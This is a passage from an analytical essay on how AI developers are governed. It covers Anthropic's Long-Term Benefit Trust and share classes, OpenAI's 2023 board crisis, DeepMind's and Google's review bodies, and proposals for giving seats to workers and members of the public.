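AI Lab Watch's remaining concern was the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement says the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must be able to. The right to enforce the trust's purpose also doesn't include a right to give the trustees orders. But stockholders seem more likely to sue trustees for being too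 cautious than for being too lax, and the people a model might harm have no comparable right.

The charter later became more protective. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no provision in the charter in force in early October 2026 that let other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still not public. The critics of 2024 had therefore shown that outsiders lacked good grounds for believing in the trust's power, but not that the trust was powerless.

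### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Anyone can now buy the ordinary shares, so Anthropic had to decide how much say the buyers would get.

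Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
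| A | The public and most insiders | The same matters as Class F, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic added the founders' share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven prospectus drafts Anthropic submitted and found that the first had no such share and left control with the trust. Anthropic justified the addition by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

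The founders' share protects the trust from outside investors. Without it, an investor who cared only about profit might hope to buy enough votes to take the other board seats and press for changes to the trust. But the share also gives more power to the founders, who include the company's chief executive and president and are therefore among the people the trust exists to check.

Employees matter to this balance because their special shares can count in a dispute with the trust. Zvi, the blogger who also examined OpenAI's embedded assessments, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He adds that an employee's number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That reduces the influence of money by giving more say to people who have given up some of their own wealth, but these employees still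 work for the chief executive.

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some ordinary requirements. Most listed companies need independent directors on the committee that nominates board members. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic has used its exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. An arrangement meant to keep directors independent of management has therefore helped give a manager a role in nominating them.

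### Who could outvote whom

The trust's share gives its trustees the sole right to elect four of the seven directors. The trustees can also remove any of those four, even if every founder, employee and public shareholder objects.

The founders effectively choose the other three. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can normally direct its 50.1 percent. They would win even if the other three founders and every public shareholder voted their own shares against them. Each founder also holds about 1.6 percent through ordinary shares, so all seven voting together have about 61 percent of the total.

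No founder can do this alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, their special share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus. Public shareholders would therefore have much more influence in a deadlock than their usual 49.9 percent suggests.

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would need their directors to do it. A simple majority of a board is normally enough, so the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but only if all four agreed. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director and try again.

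A vacancy would change the result. In early October, loops counted only three sitting directors chosen by the trust, because its fourth seat was empty. The other three, elected by other stockholders, included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so he could have saved his own job in a three-to-three vote, although a court might have objected to his casting the deciding vote. Leaving one seat unfilled was enough to end the trust's majority, without any change to its formal powers. At one point in 2026 the trust itself had only three trustees, though its design calls for five.

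If a fully staffed board dismissed the chief executive, the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to reverse the decision, because it carries no vote on the trust's directors. They would have to change the trust. On Zvi's reading, they could do that if enough employees joined them, so the employees might decide the outcome. The 75 and 85 percent thresholds come from the 2024 charter, which Anthropic has since amended, so they can't be used to establish how large a coalition the founders would need now.

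The balance will shift again when the founders leave. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the special share without paying for it. Zvi notes that the employees' special shares expire at the same time. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would choose the other directors. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so even an investor with most of the ordinary votes would need several elections to fill the remaining seats. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. For now, its position is strong against investors but weaker against founders backed by staff.

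### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

The staff decided a similar dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, though they had no vote. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. Most of the directors held no shares in the business. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the company but had no seat on the board.

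On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati became interim chief executive, but within three days the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

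Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal, which he now said he regretted. By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had announced Altman's return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

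Nobody had overruled the directors by a formal vote. They could legally have kept Altman out, but they might have been left with a company with almost no employees. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose investigation concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

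Some of the employees' support for Altman may have been self-interested. OpenAI was preparing a sale that would have let staff cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Self-interest is not a full explanation, though, because employees also had no evidence with which to judge the decision, and the directors refused to provide it even as the company fell apart. In Hurd's terms, the directors could neither coerce hundreds of engineers nor appeal to their interests, so they depended on the staff believing that the board had a right to decide, a belief they had done little to earn.

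The directors were also poorly informed. Toner has said they learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. A board that depends on the chief executive for its information will find it hard to build a convincing case against him, and may feel it has to act before he finds out. Better information and a slower process would at least have given employees reasons to weigh against the value of their shares, though the decision might still have been reversed, since Microsoft could have offered them jobs anyway.

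Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem. If the directors they appointed dismissed the chief executive, his colleagues could threaten to resign, whatever the charter said. Employees' voting rights might make such a dispute less chaotic, because staff who objected could vote instead of leaving. But those rights would also make it easier for a popular chief executive to turn the workforce against the trust.

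### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had far less power than OpenAI's directors but explained themselves better. The health division of DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. In 2016, the company invited a panel of public figures to examine the division's work and report on it every year. The reviewers were unpaid, had a budget to commission outside research, and could publish what they found.

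In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In their first annual report that month, the panel's reviewers criticised the unclear original agreement and DeepMind's failure to engage the public early enough. In their second report, in June 2018, they worried that DeepMind might gain too much market power over health services, and asked how the division could keep its promises if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to break them.

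Five months later, Google announced that the Streams team would move into a new division, Google Health, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British business and would probably not suit a global one.

This may well have been the real reason, since the reviewers' criticism was measured enough that Google had little need to silence it. But a body's independence shouldn't depend on the motives of whoever closes it. The reviewers had access to the division's work and freedom to speak, and they lost both through a decision they had no say in. The closure also partly answered their question about Alphabet, because it showed that DeepMind could not guarantee even the survival of its own review panel.

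The reviewers' reports remained available after the panel closed, and anyone could still use the questions in them to examine Google Health. OpenAI's directors published almost nothing, so after they left the board the public knew little of their case against Altman until some of them began to speak. A panel with no formal power should therefore publish early and often, because its published work will remain even if the company closes the panel.

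A contract could have protected the panel better without burdening Google much. It might have required Google to give a year's notice, explain the closure publicly and pay for a final report. Google or Alphabet would have had to make the commitment, because a division can't bind the parent company that can dissolve it.

### Who can remove the trustees?

Abolishing the override and making Anthropic's trust permanent would increase the trust's independence, but it would also let a handful of people who choose their own successors decide indefinitely who holds most of the board seats at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They could become lazy or corrupt, or develop eccentric ideas about what benefits humanity, and no voter, employee or shareholder could replace them. In Bovens's terms, no forum could impose consequences on them. Barnett and Finnemore's account of insulated officials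 at the World Bank suggests how such a group might go wrong while sincerely believing in its mission.

Trustees need to be independent of the people they check, but they can still answer to others. In most democracies, for example, a government that loses a case can't dismiss the judge who decided it. But judges must give reasons, higher courts can reverse their rulings, and a separate process can remove them for serious misconduct. Judges therefore answer to people who have no stake in the particular ruling for how they do their job.

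Anthropic's trust is accountable mostly to the wrong people. Those with a known right to enforce it are the company and its larger stockholders, and those who may be able to overrule it are the founders and employees. All of them are affected by Anthropic's share price, its management or both. Consulting the chief executive about new trustees also gives him some influence over the people who may one day have to consider dismissing him.

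An outside enforcer would be an improvement. The trust agreement already names who may enforce it, and Anthropic could presumably add someone with no financial interest in the company, such as a retired judge. This person could ask a court to remove a trustee for neglect or dishonesty, but not for electing a director whom the founders disliked. Anthropic could also publish the agreement in full, and the trustees could report each year how often they asked for information and how often the company refused.

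Opponents of this design can point out that "misconduct" can be interpreted broadly and that outsiders have their own interests. A government that wanted Anthropic's models for its armed forces might press the enforcer to treat a trustee's resistance as neglect. Requiring a court to agree would make such pressure harder to apply, but not impossible. The arrangement would also be slow. If the trustees made a disastrous mistake in a crisis, stockholders could probably act faster than a judge.

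Anthropic therefore has a good argument for keeping some way to change an experimental structure. The company could do this without leaving the decision to insiders alone. For example, founders and employees might keep their power to amend the trust, but have to publish the proposed change, wait six months and let the trustees reply. Trustees could then oppose the chief executive without risking the immediate loss of their powers, and everyone else would have time to judge whether the trustees should keep those powers.

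## Membership: who sits on the body and whom they stand for

Even if no one could dismiss Anthropic's trustees, they might know too little about AI, or about the people it affects, to use their position well, so much depends on who they are. A developer can give four reasons for offering someone a seat on a body that checks it. The person may have expertise the body needs, represent people affected by its decisions, or have nothing to gain or lose from those decisions. The person may also hold political views that the other members don't, so that people who share those views will take the body seriously.

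Expertise mainly supports substantive legitimacy. A virologist can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, so a committee that includes one should make fewer mistakes. A member who represents those affected supports procedural legitimacy, because she gives them a hearing when the committee decides. She may also improve the results by noticing a harm the experts overlooked. Independence of interest makes a body more impartial, which also supports procedural legitimacy. Political breadth does most for perceived legitimacy, because people are more likely to believe in a body that includes someone who thinks as they do. It can also expose assumptions about values that like-minded members would not question.

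The reasons for choosing members often favour different people. Those who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer, have worked there, or own shares in it. OpenAI removed its chief executive and technical staff from its Safety and Security Committee, as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported in September 2024. The change made the committee more independent, but it lost every member who worked at the company.

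Representation conflicts with independence if independence means having no stake in the outcome. A hospital's head of computer security has a stake in whether a developer releases a model that can break into hospital computer systems, and that stake is the reason to give her a seat. A sensible rule would exclude people with a financial interest in the company and allow people it might harm.

### Google's council

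In March 2019, Google formed an outside council without making clear which of these reasons applied to which member. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. The council would consider hard questions about facial recognition and fairness under Google's AI Principles, which the company had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its military work. Google planned four meetings during 2019 and a published summary of the discussions. Members would speak for themselves, not for their employers.

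| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Economist who studies privacy, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Applied mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa |
| Joanna Bryson | Researcher in psychology, AI and AI ethics, University of Bath |
| William Burns | Former US deputy secretary of state, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
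| De Kai | Researcher in machine translation, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of digital ethics, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, which works on automation and drones for the energy and defence industries |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |

Expertise explains why most of the people were on the list. The longer biographies that Google (2019) issued mention, for example, that Gibbens had managed engineering for the Global Hawk military drone and that De Kai's centre had launched the first web translator. James had worked in government under a governor of Virginia and both Presidents Bush, but her biography mentions no work on technology.

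Bryson (2019) asked Google how it had chosen the members of ATEAC, and reports in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that it wanted people who knew things its own staff didn't, would criticise the company bluntly, and were willing to listen and change their minds. Google wanted a diverse group but didn't intend any member to represent a particular class of people. Bryson adds that the council was never an ethics board and was never supposed to control Google.

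Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying he didn't believe this was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion. Two days later, a group of employees published a letter demanding that Google remove James. By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives a later total of 2,476 employees, and Common Dreams (2019) reported that more than 300 outside experts and campaigners had joined them. The MIT Technology Review article also reports that Gibbens was controversial because of her company's defence work.

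On 4 April, Google cancelled the council before it had ever met, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". Acquisti is the only member Time reports as having pulled out by then, so the collapse wasn't caused by members leaving.

### An unfit member or an excluded view?

The employees argued that James's views made her unfit for the council's work in particular. In a letter that Gizmodo reprinted, they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They wrote that AI systems had failed to recognise trans people, hear higher voices well and "see" women of colour, and that governments could use AI to surveil immigrants. Their objection was that someone who opposed legal protection for these groups would be advising Google on how to treat them fairly. They wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the centre of decision-making"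 instead.

James thought Google had excluded her for being a conservative. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) rejected the accusations against her as character assassination. She was a 69-year-old black woman who, at 12, had been one of two dozen black children to integrate a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. Her foundation depended on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach people. She worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative views, but the invitation had reassured her. After the cancellation, she asked why conservatives should defend Google against left-wing policies that threatened its business.

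Penny Nance, a conservative campaigner writing for Fox News, extended the argument to Google's users. If James's views disqualified her, Nance wrote, nobody with traditional Christian views on marriage could hold a leading position at the company. She doubted that all of Google's users could trust it unless it resolved this contradiction. Both articles show how the decision could look to people who had little interest in AI ethics, though they don't show how many conservatives lost confidence in Google.

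Part of the trouble was that James's critics and defenders judged her membership by different criteria. The employees asked whether she could be trusted to consider the people AI might harm, while James and Nance asked whether the council included people with their politics. Google could have settled which question mattered, but it seems to have given inconsistent answers. Bryson understood that no member represented a group, but according to the employees' letter, the person who took credit for appointing James said she was there for "diversity of thought". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have wanted to appease its right-wing critics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness".

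The employees had the better argument about James herself. She headed an organisation that campaigns against legal protections for gay and transgender people, which made her a poor choice to advise on whether algorithms treat them fairly. Political breadth is a reason to appoint some conservatives, but it doesn't show that any particular conservative is suited to the work. Google could have looked for one who had studied surveillance or privacy and could inform the council about AI as well as conservative opinion.

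But the argument doesn't justify leaving conservatives off such a council altogether. A council that advises on technology used by billions of people will have to deal with users who disagree about marriage, immigration and much else. If it excludes everyone whose views offend a large part of the staff, it will mostly learn what the staff already think. The letter asked Google to remove one member, not to exclude everyone with such views, but Google closed the whole council.

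Bryson thought the closure would leave disadvantaged people less safe. At its first meeting, the council was going to spend a full day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition, and she believed its outspoken members would have found weaknesses. Google could have ignored them, so the loss may have been small. But the people the letter was meant to protect lost whatever scrutiny the other members would have provided, and they didn't get the seats requested in the letter either.

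A slower appointment process might have saved the council. Bryson admits she hadn't looked up her fellow members before the controversy began, because the email naming them arrived while she was busy. If Google had first published its criteria and asked its staff and outside groups to comment on a list of candidates, it would have heard the objections to James before promising her a seat. It could then have chosen someone else or explained why it still wanted her.

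### DeepMind's unnamed board

DeepMind avoided a dispute of this kind because it didn't disclose who sat on its ethics board. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board when it bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, who understood that Google hadn't made the highest offer and that DeepMind had accepted it partly because of this promise. If he is right, DeepMind's owners gave up money partly to get the board, which is better evidence of sincerity than most companies can offer.

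The public learned of the board only through a leak. In January 2016, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called it an internal board and said that the company had "convened" it and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later, a spokesperson asked about this comment said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, who would need time to learn about the field. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the board consisted of employees, independent experts or both, and DeepMind repeatedly refused to name its members. *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* (Currier, 2019) quotes a Forbes article reporting that the board was still "shrouded in mystery" in the week Google announced its other council.

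The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the lack of news about the board. He told The Guardian that the board dealt with long-term issues, so doing the work well was probably more important than doing it quickly. Secrecy might also protect members from lobbying, or from the kind of hostility James described. These are good reasons for keeping some discussions private, but weaker reasons for withholding names. Without names, nobody outside could check whether the members were experts, whether they had money in Google, or whether any of them knew much about the lives of people the technology might affect. DeepMind did publish the names of its health division's reviewers, so it evidently didn't think naming people made such work impossible.

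Google's employees could object to James only because Google had made her appointment public. The dispute embarrassed the company, but it gave the public a chance to find a questionable appointment before the council advised on anything. Nobody outside DeepMind would have known if its board had an equally questionable member.

### Anthropic's trustees

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, three of the five trustees ran charities. Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, which runs health programmes in poor countries, and Zachary Robinson ran a charity in the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The other two were Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation and had worked in American intelligence research, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

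By 2026, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, had joined the trust. In January of that year, Bahl and Robinson left and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had served three US administrations and helped lead a state working group on advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) quotes Shah, the trust's chair, as saying that it needed leaders who understood AI's role in "geopolitical competition". Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expected him to help the company anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies.

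The trust's latest appointment departs from this move towards security and public policy. Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report by Fortune, says Stubbs filled one of two vacancies and lists Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the other trustees. Those three and the two vacancies account for all five of the trust's places, so Cuéllar had probably left by then.

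The newer trustees should help when Anthropic deals with governments, which may find a former central banker more credible than the head of a charity. Their experience also suits the trust's main job of choosing directors. But national security specialists may be more inclined than others to see AI as a contest between countries, and so to regard delay as dangerous. None of the four trustees on Fortune's list was an AI researcher, although Stubbs has written about the problems of reproducing research done with AI models. The trustees will need to rely on others when a dispute depends on how a model behaves.

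Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke, ex-US Fed Chair, joins Anthropic's AI benefit trust* quotes Shah describing Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" as the standard for trustees. This standard doesn't mention representation. Before her departure, Bahl brought knowledge of the circumstances of people in poor countries, as Shah still does, but those people hadn't chosen her and couldn't have replaced her. All four trustees on Fortune's list work for American institutions, although the trust's purpose concerns all of humanity.

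### Paul Christiano and OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more technical knowledge than Anthropic's trust, and it needs more because it reviews models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. Its other three members in 2024 were Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, two years after leaving Anthropic's trust to work for the US government.

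He is an unusually well-qualified reviewer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. He is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board.

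A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That title refers to his government job, so the recusal doesn't stop him from reviewing OpenAI's models for the committee. He will stay out of the government's tests so that he isn't judging OpenAI or its competitors on the public's behalf while he helps to govern the company.

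The recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest more than it protects the committee. OpenAI hasn't said what Christiano may tell the committee about rival models he worked on earlier, or whether he would recuse himself from a dispute between OpenAI and the government. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and the committee may have to decide how much weight to give METR's findings about OpenAI. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people have the expertise. A public list of each member's past employers and current interests would let outsiders judge those ties.

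Christiano's account of his appointment was blunter than OpenAI's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he wanted people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

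Christiano has made it harder for OpenAI to cite his presence as proof that its models are safe, though readers may remember the appointment better than the statement. He has also given outsiders a standard for judging his own committee, which still publishes very little that anyone could verify.

### What the make-up of a panel changes

Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo tested how a panel's membership affects people's view of its decisions in *All Male Panels?* (2019). In survey experiments, a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a panel of legislators that was either all male or half women. The panel's decision either favoured women's interests or went against them.

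People saw the process as more legitimate when the panel had equal numbers of men and women, whatever it decided and whichever issue it was considering. They were also more willing to trust the institution and accept its decisions. The panel's make-up affected views of the decision itself mainly when the decision went against women. People found such decisions more acceptable if women had helped to make them, and there were signs that this effect was stronger among men.

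When a panel that included women decided against what most people regard as women's interests, respondents might reasonably have inferred that it had heard the arguments on the other side. But the respondents didn't know what the women on the panel had said or how they had voted. A developer could exploit this inference by appointing a few members from a group that its models put at risk, outvoting them, and announcing that the group had taken part. The experiment concerned elected legislators, whom voters can remove, so its results may not fully apply to people a company picks.

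Research ethics committees have seated outsiders for much longer. In the United States, a committee that reviews federally funded studies on people must have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one who has no other connection to the institution. The same person can meet both requirements.

Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of institutional review boards for *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012). They were often unsure whom the community members were supposed to represent, since a large city contains many communities, none of which had elected anyone. Community members sometimes struggled with the science, but they were useful in reviewing consent forms because people without scientific training can spot sentences a patient wouldn't understand. Interviews can't show whether these members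 made research safer, but they suggest giving lay members tasks for which an outside view is an advantage.

### Seats for workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues for giving employees formal power over AI developers. AI is hard to regulate, she says, because it keeps changing and companies learn about its dangers long before governments do. Governments therefore risk either hindering useful work with clumsy rules or adopting weak rules that the companies have shaped. She considers whistleblower protections inadequate, partly because companies can buy departing employees' silence with generous severance deals. She concludes that the people who build AI, whom she calls "the real experts", should share in decisions as they are made.

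Under her proposal, a developer would have two boards, one representing investors and the other representing workers. The boards would elect top management together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. She compares this to Britain's Parliament, where it would now seem ridiculous for a House of Lords full of property owners to govern without a House of Commons. Her proposal would go further than the system in large German companies, where workers elect half the supervisory board but investors choose its chair, who breaks ties.

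The usual objections to lay members are weak when applied to a workers' board with a veto. Many employees understand the models better than investors do. The board would also include people from sales and accounts, but they would know which colleagues to ask. Secrecy is a smaller problem than it would be with outsiders, because the company already trusts employees with confidential information, though their representatives would need access beyond their own teams. The veto also makes it hard to dismiss the board as a token gesture.

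The workers' interests are a more serious problem. Many employees of AI developers own shares, so a delayed release can cost them money as well as investors. In 2023, when many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares, almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave unless its directors gave way. Under Ferreras's plan, employee representatives would have had a formal say in whether Sam Altman kept his job. This might have forced the directors to explain themselves, but it might also have made a popular chief executive almost impossible to remove.

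Employees don't always side with management. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and they argue that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". Thousands of Google's employees signed a petition opposing its choice of James. But petitions record only the people who agree, and the Google signatories were roughly 2.5 percent of the about 100,000 people its parent company employed in 2019. An elected workers' board would give a better idea of what employees as a whole thought.

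Even a board that perfectly reflected the staff wouldn't represent the public. People who work at an AI developer have chosen to build the technology and may be more hopeful or more worried about it than people in other jobs. Ferreras writes that workers hold the kinds of ethical concerns society wants in AI development, but she gives no evidence that their concerns match the public's. She also writes that managers' only stated duty is to maximise shareholder value, which isn't true of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

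A narrower version of her plan would keep most of its advantages. Employees could elect two members of the committee that reviews releases, and the company would be barred from dismissing those members for what they did there. They could bring the committee any incident they thought serious, even if executives considered it too small to report. They could also delay a release, but not force one or save a chief executive's job. If they misused this power to protect their own jobs, the harm to the public would be limited to a delayed product.

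### Seats for people outside the company

The case for seating affected members of the public is that they bear part of the risk, and a committee of experts and employees may weigh that risk differently than they would. The employees who wrote to Google made this case when they asked for seats for vulnerable communities.

A patient is as entitled as a machine learning professor to an opinion on how much danger is acceptable in return for which benefits, because that is not a technical question. A company could object that people like her don't know enough. She can't judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills is sound, but experts can explain the result to her. She would need time, pay and an adviser of her own to understand what she was told.

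Some of the information a safety committee sees is too dangerous to share widely. That is a reason to check outside members' backgrounds and bind them to confidentiality, as companies already do with outside assessors, but not to exclude them. Members seldom need the dangerous details. For example, they can decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major attack is tolerable without reading the instructions for carrying it out.

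Tokenism is hard to prevent. One lay member among ten specialists will often defer to them, and the company can still advertise her presence. Appointing three lay members and letting them publish a dissent would help. The company shouldn't choose them, because it would be tempted to pick people who are easy to work with. Hospital associations or consumer groups could nominate them, or the company could draw names by lot, as courts do for juries.

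No committee could seat everyone a model might affect, or even someone from every country. People who would benefit from a model have a claim to a seat too. If a committee included a hospital's head of security, who fears cyberattacks, but no patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, it would hear from only one of the groups its decisions could hurt. If both had seats, the experts would at least have to explain their decision to someone it hurt.

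## Bodies that developers run together

A hospital's head of security with a seat on OpenAI's safety committee could help hold back OpenAI's next model, but not a similar model from Google. A body that several developers run together could set one rule for all of them. This matters because one developer's release can lead another to lower its safety requirements, and OpenAI has a rule for doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each developer can slow only its own work, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

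Companies are harder to govern as members than people are. A large developer can afford tests that would bankrupt a small one, and a company whose models can break into computers creates different risks from one that sells a homework helper. Some companies also join reluctantly. If every member must agree to a rule, the least willing member decides how strict it is, but if a majority can impose it, the outvoted members may leave. The members also pay the body's staff, who therefore answer first to the companies they are meant to restrain.

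### Free-riding and joining for cover

Free-riding means enjoying the benefits of a shared effort without contributing to it. Suppose four developers can each spend $10 million a year on extra safety tests, and each company's tests save all four of them $4 million apiece in expected losses from accidents and the backlash that would follow. If all four run the tests, each spends $10 million and saves $16 million. But a company that stops testing saves $10 million and loses only $4 million, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, none of them runs the tests and they all miss out on the savings. A fine of more than $6 million would make testing the cheaper choice, provided that someone could detect the missing tests and the company couldn't avoid the fine by leaving the group.

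Adverse selection occurs when an offer mostly attracts the people its makers least want. In an industry association, careless firms join to appear responsible. Suppose an association charges $2 million a year for the use of its logo and never checks on its members. A careful developer that customers already trust might gain only $1 million from the logo, so it stays out. A careless one might gain $5 million because the logo reassures customers and legislators, so it joins. Customers who understood this would trust a developer less for displaying the logo.

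### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The Partnership is a nonprofit that also admits universities, media organisations and campaign groups, and its membership grew to more than 100. The founders planned a board with equal numbers of company representatives and people from outside the industry, which gave outsiders a stronger formal position than they have on any developer's own safety committee.

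The Partnership mostly produces research and guidance. In 2019 it published a report criticizing the software American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It later launched a public database of AI incidents, and published both a framework for the responsible use of AI-generated media and guidance on releasing large models safely. Companies that support the media framework agree to contribute case studies of how they have applied it, which outsiders can check. But the Partnership can't fine a member that ignores its guidance, or block the member's product.

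The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that groups like itself had a shrinking role. It had also come to favour an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, which a partnership that included companies developing such technology was unlikely to support.

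Any body that includes the sellers of a product will disappoint members who want to ban it, so the disagreement about facial recognition is weak evidence of how well the Partnership worked. The complaint about consultation is more serious, because campaign groups have little reason to lend a joint body their credibility if their membership doesn't change how the companies behave. But Access Now was one member among many, unlike the nine people who left Axon's ethics board, and the Partnership could easily continue without it.

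A year before the resignation, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) used the Partnership as an example of a membership that companies can cite to fend off binding law. This repeats the ethics washing argument, and Hagendorff offers no evidence that the Partnership persuaded any legislator. Access Now's experience supports a narrower criticism, that the Partnership admitted outsiders but gave them little influence over the member companies.

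### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller and closer to decisions about the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum admits only companies that develop such models and can show a commitment to safety. Representatives of the member companies govern it, and campaign groups, customers and workers have no vote.

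The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for biological risk and writing a safety framework. Together with charitable donors, it created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about threats, flaws in their models and worrying new capabilities.

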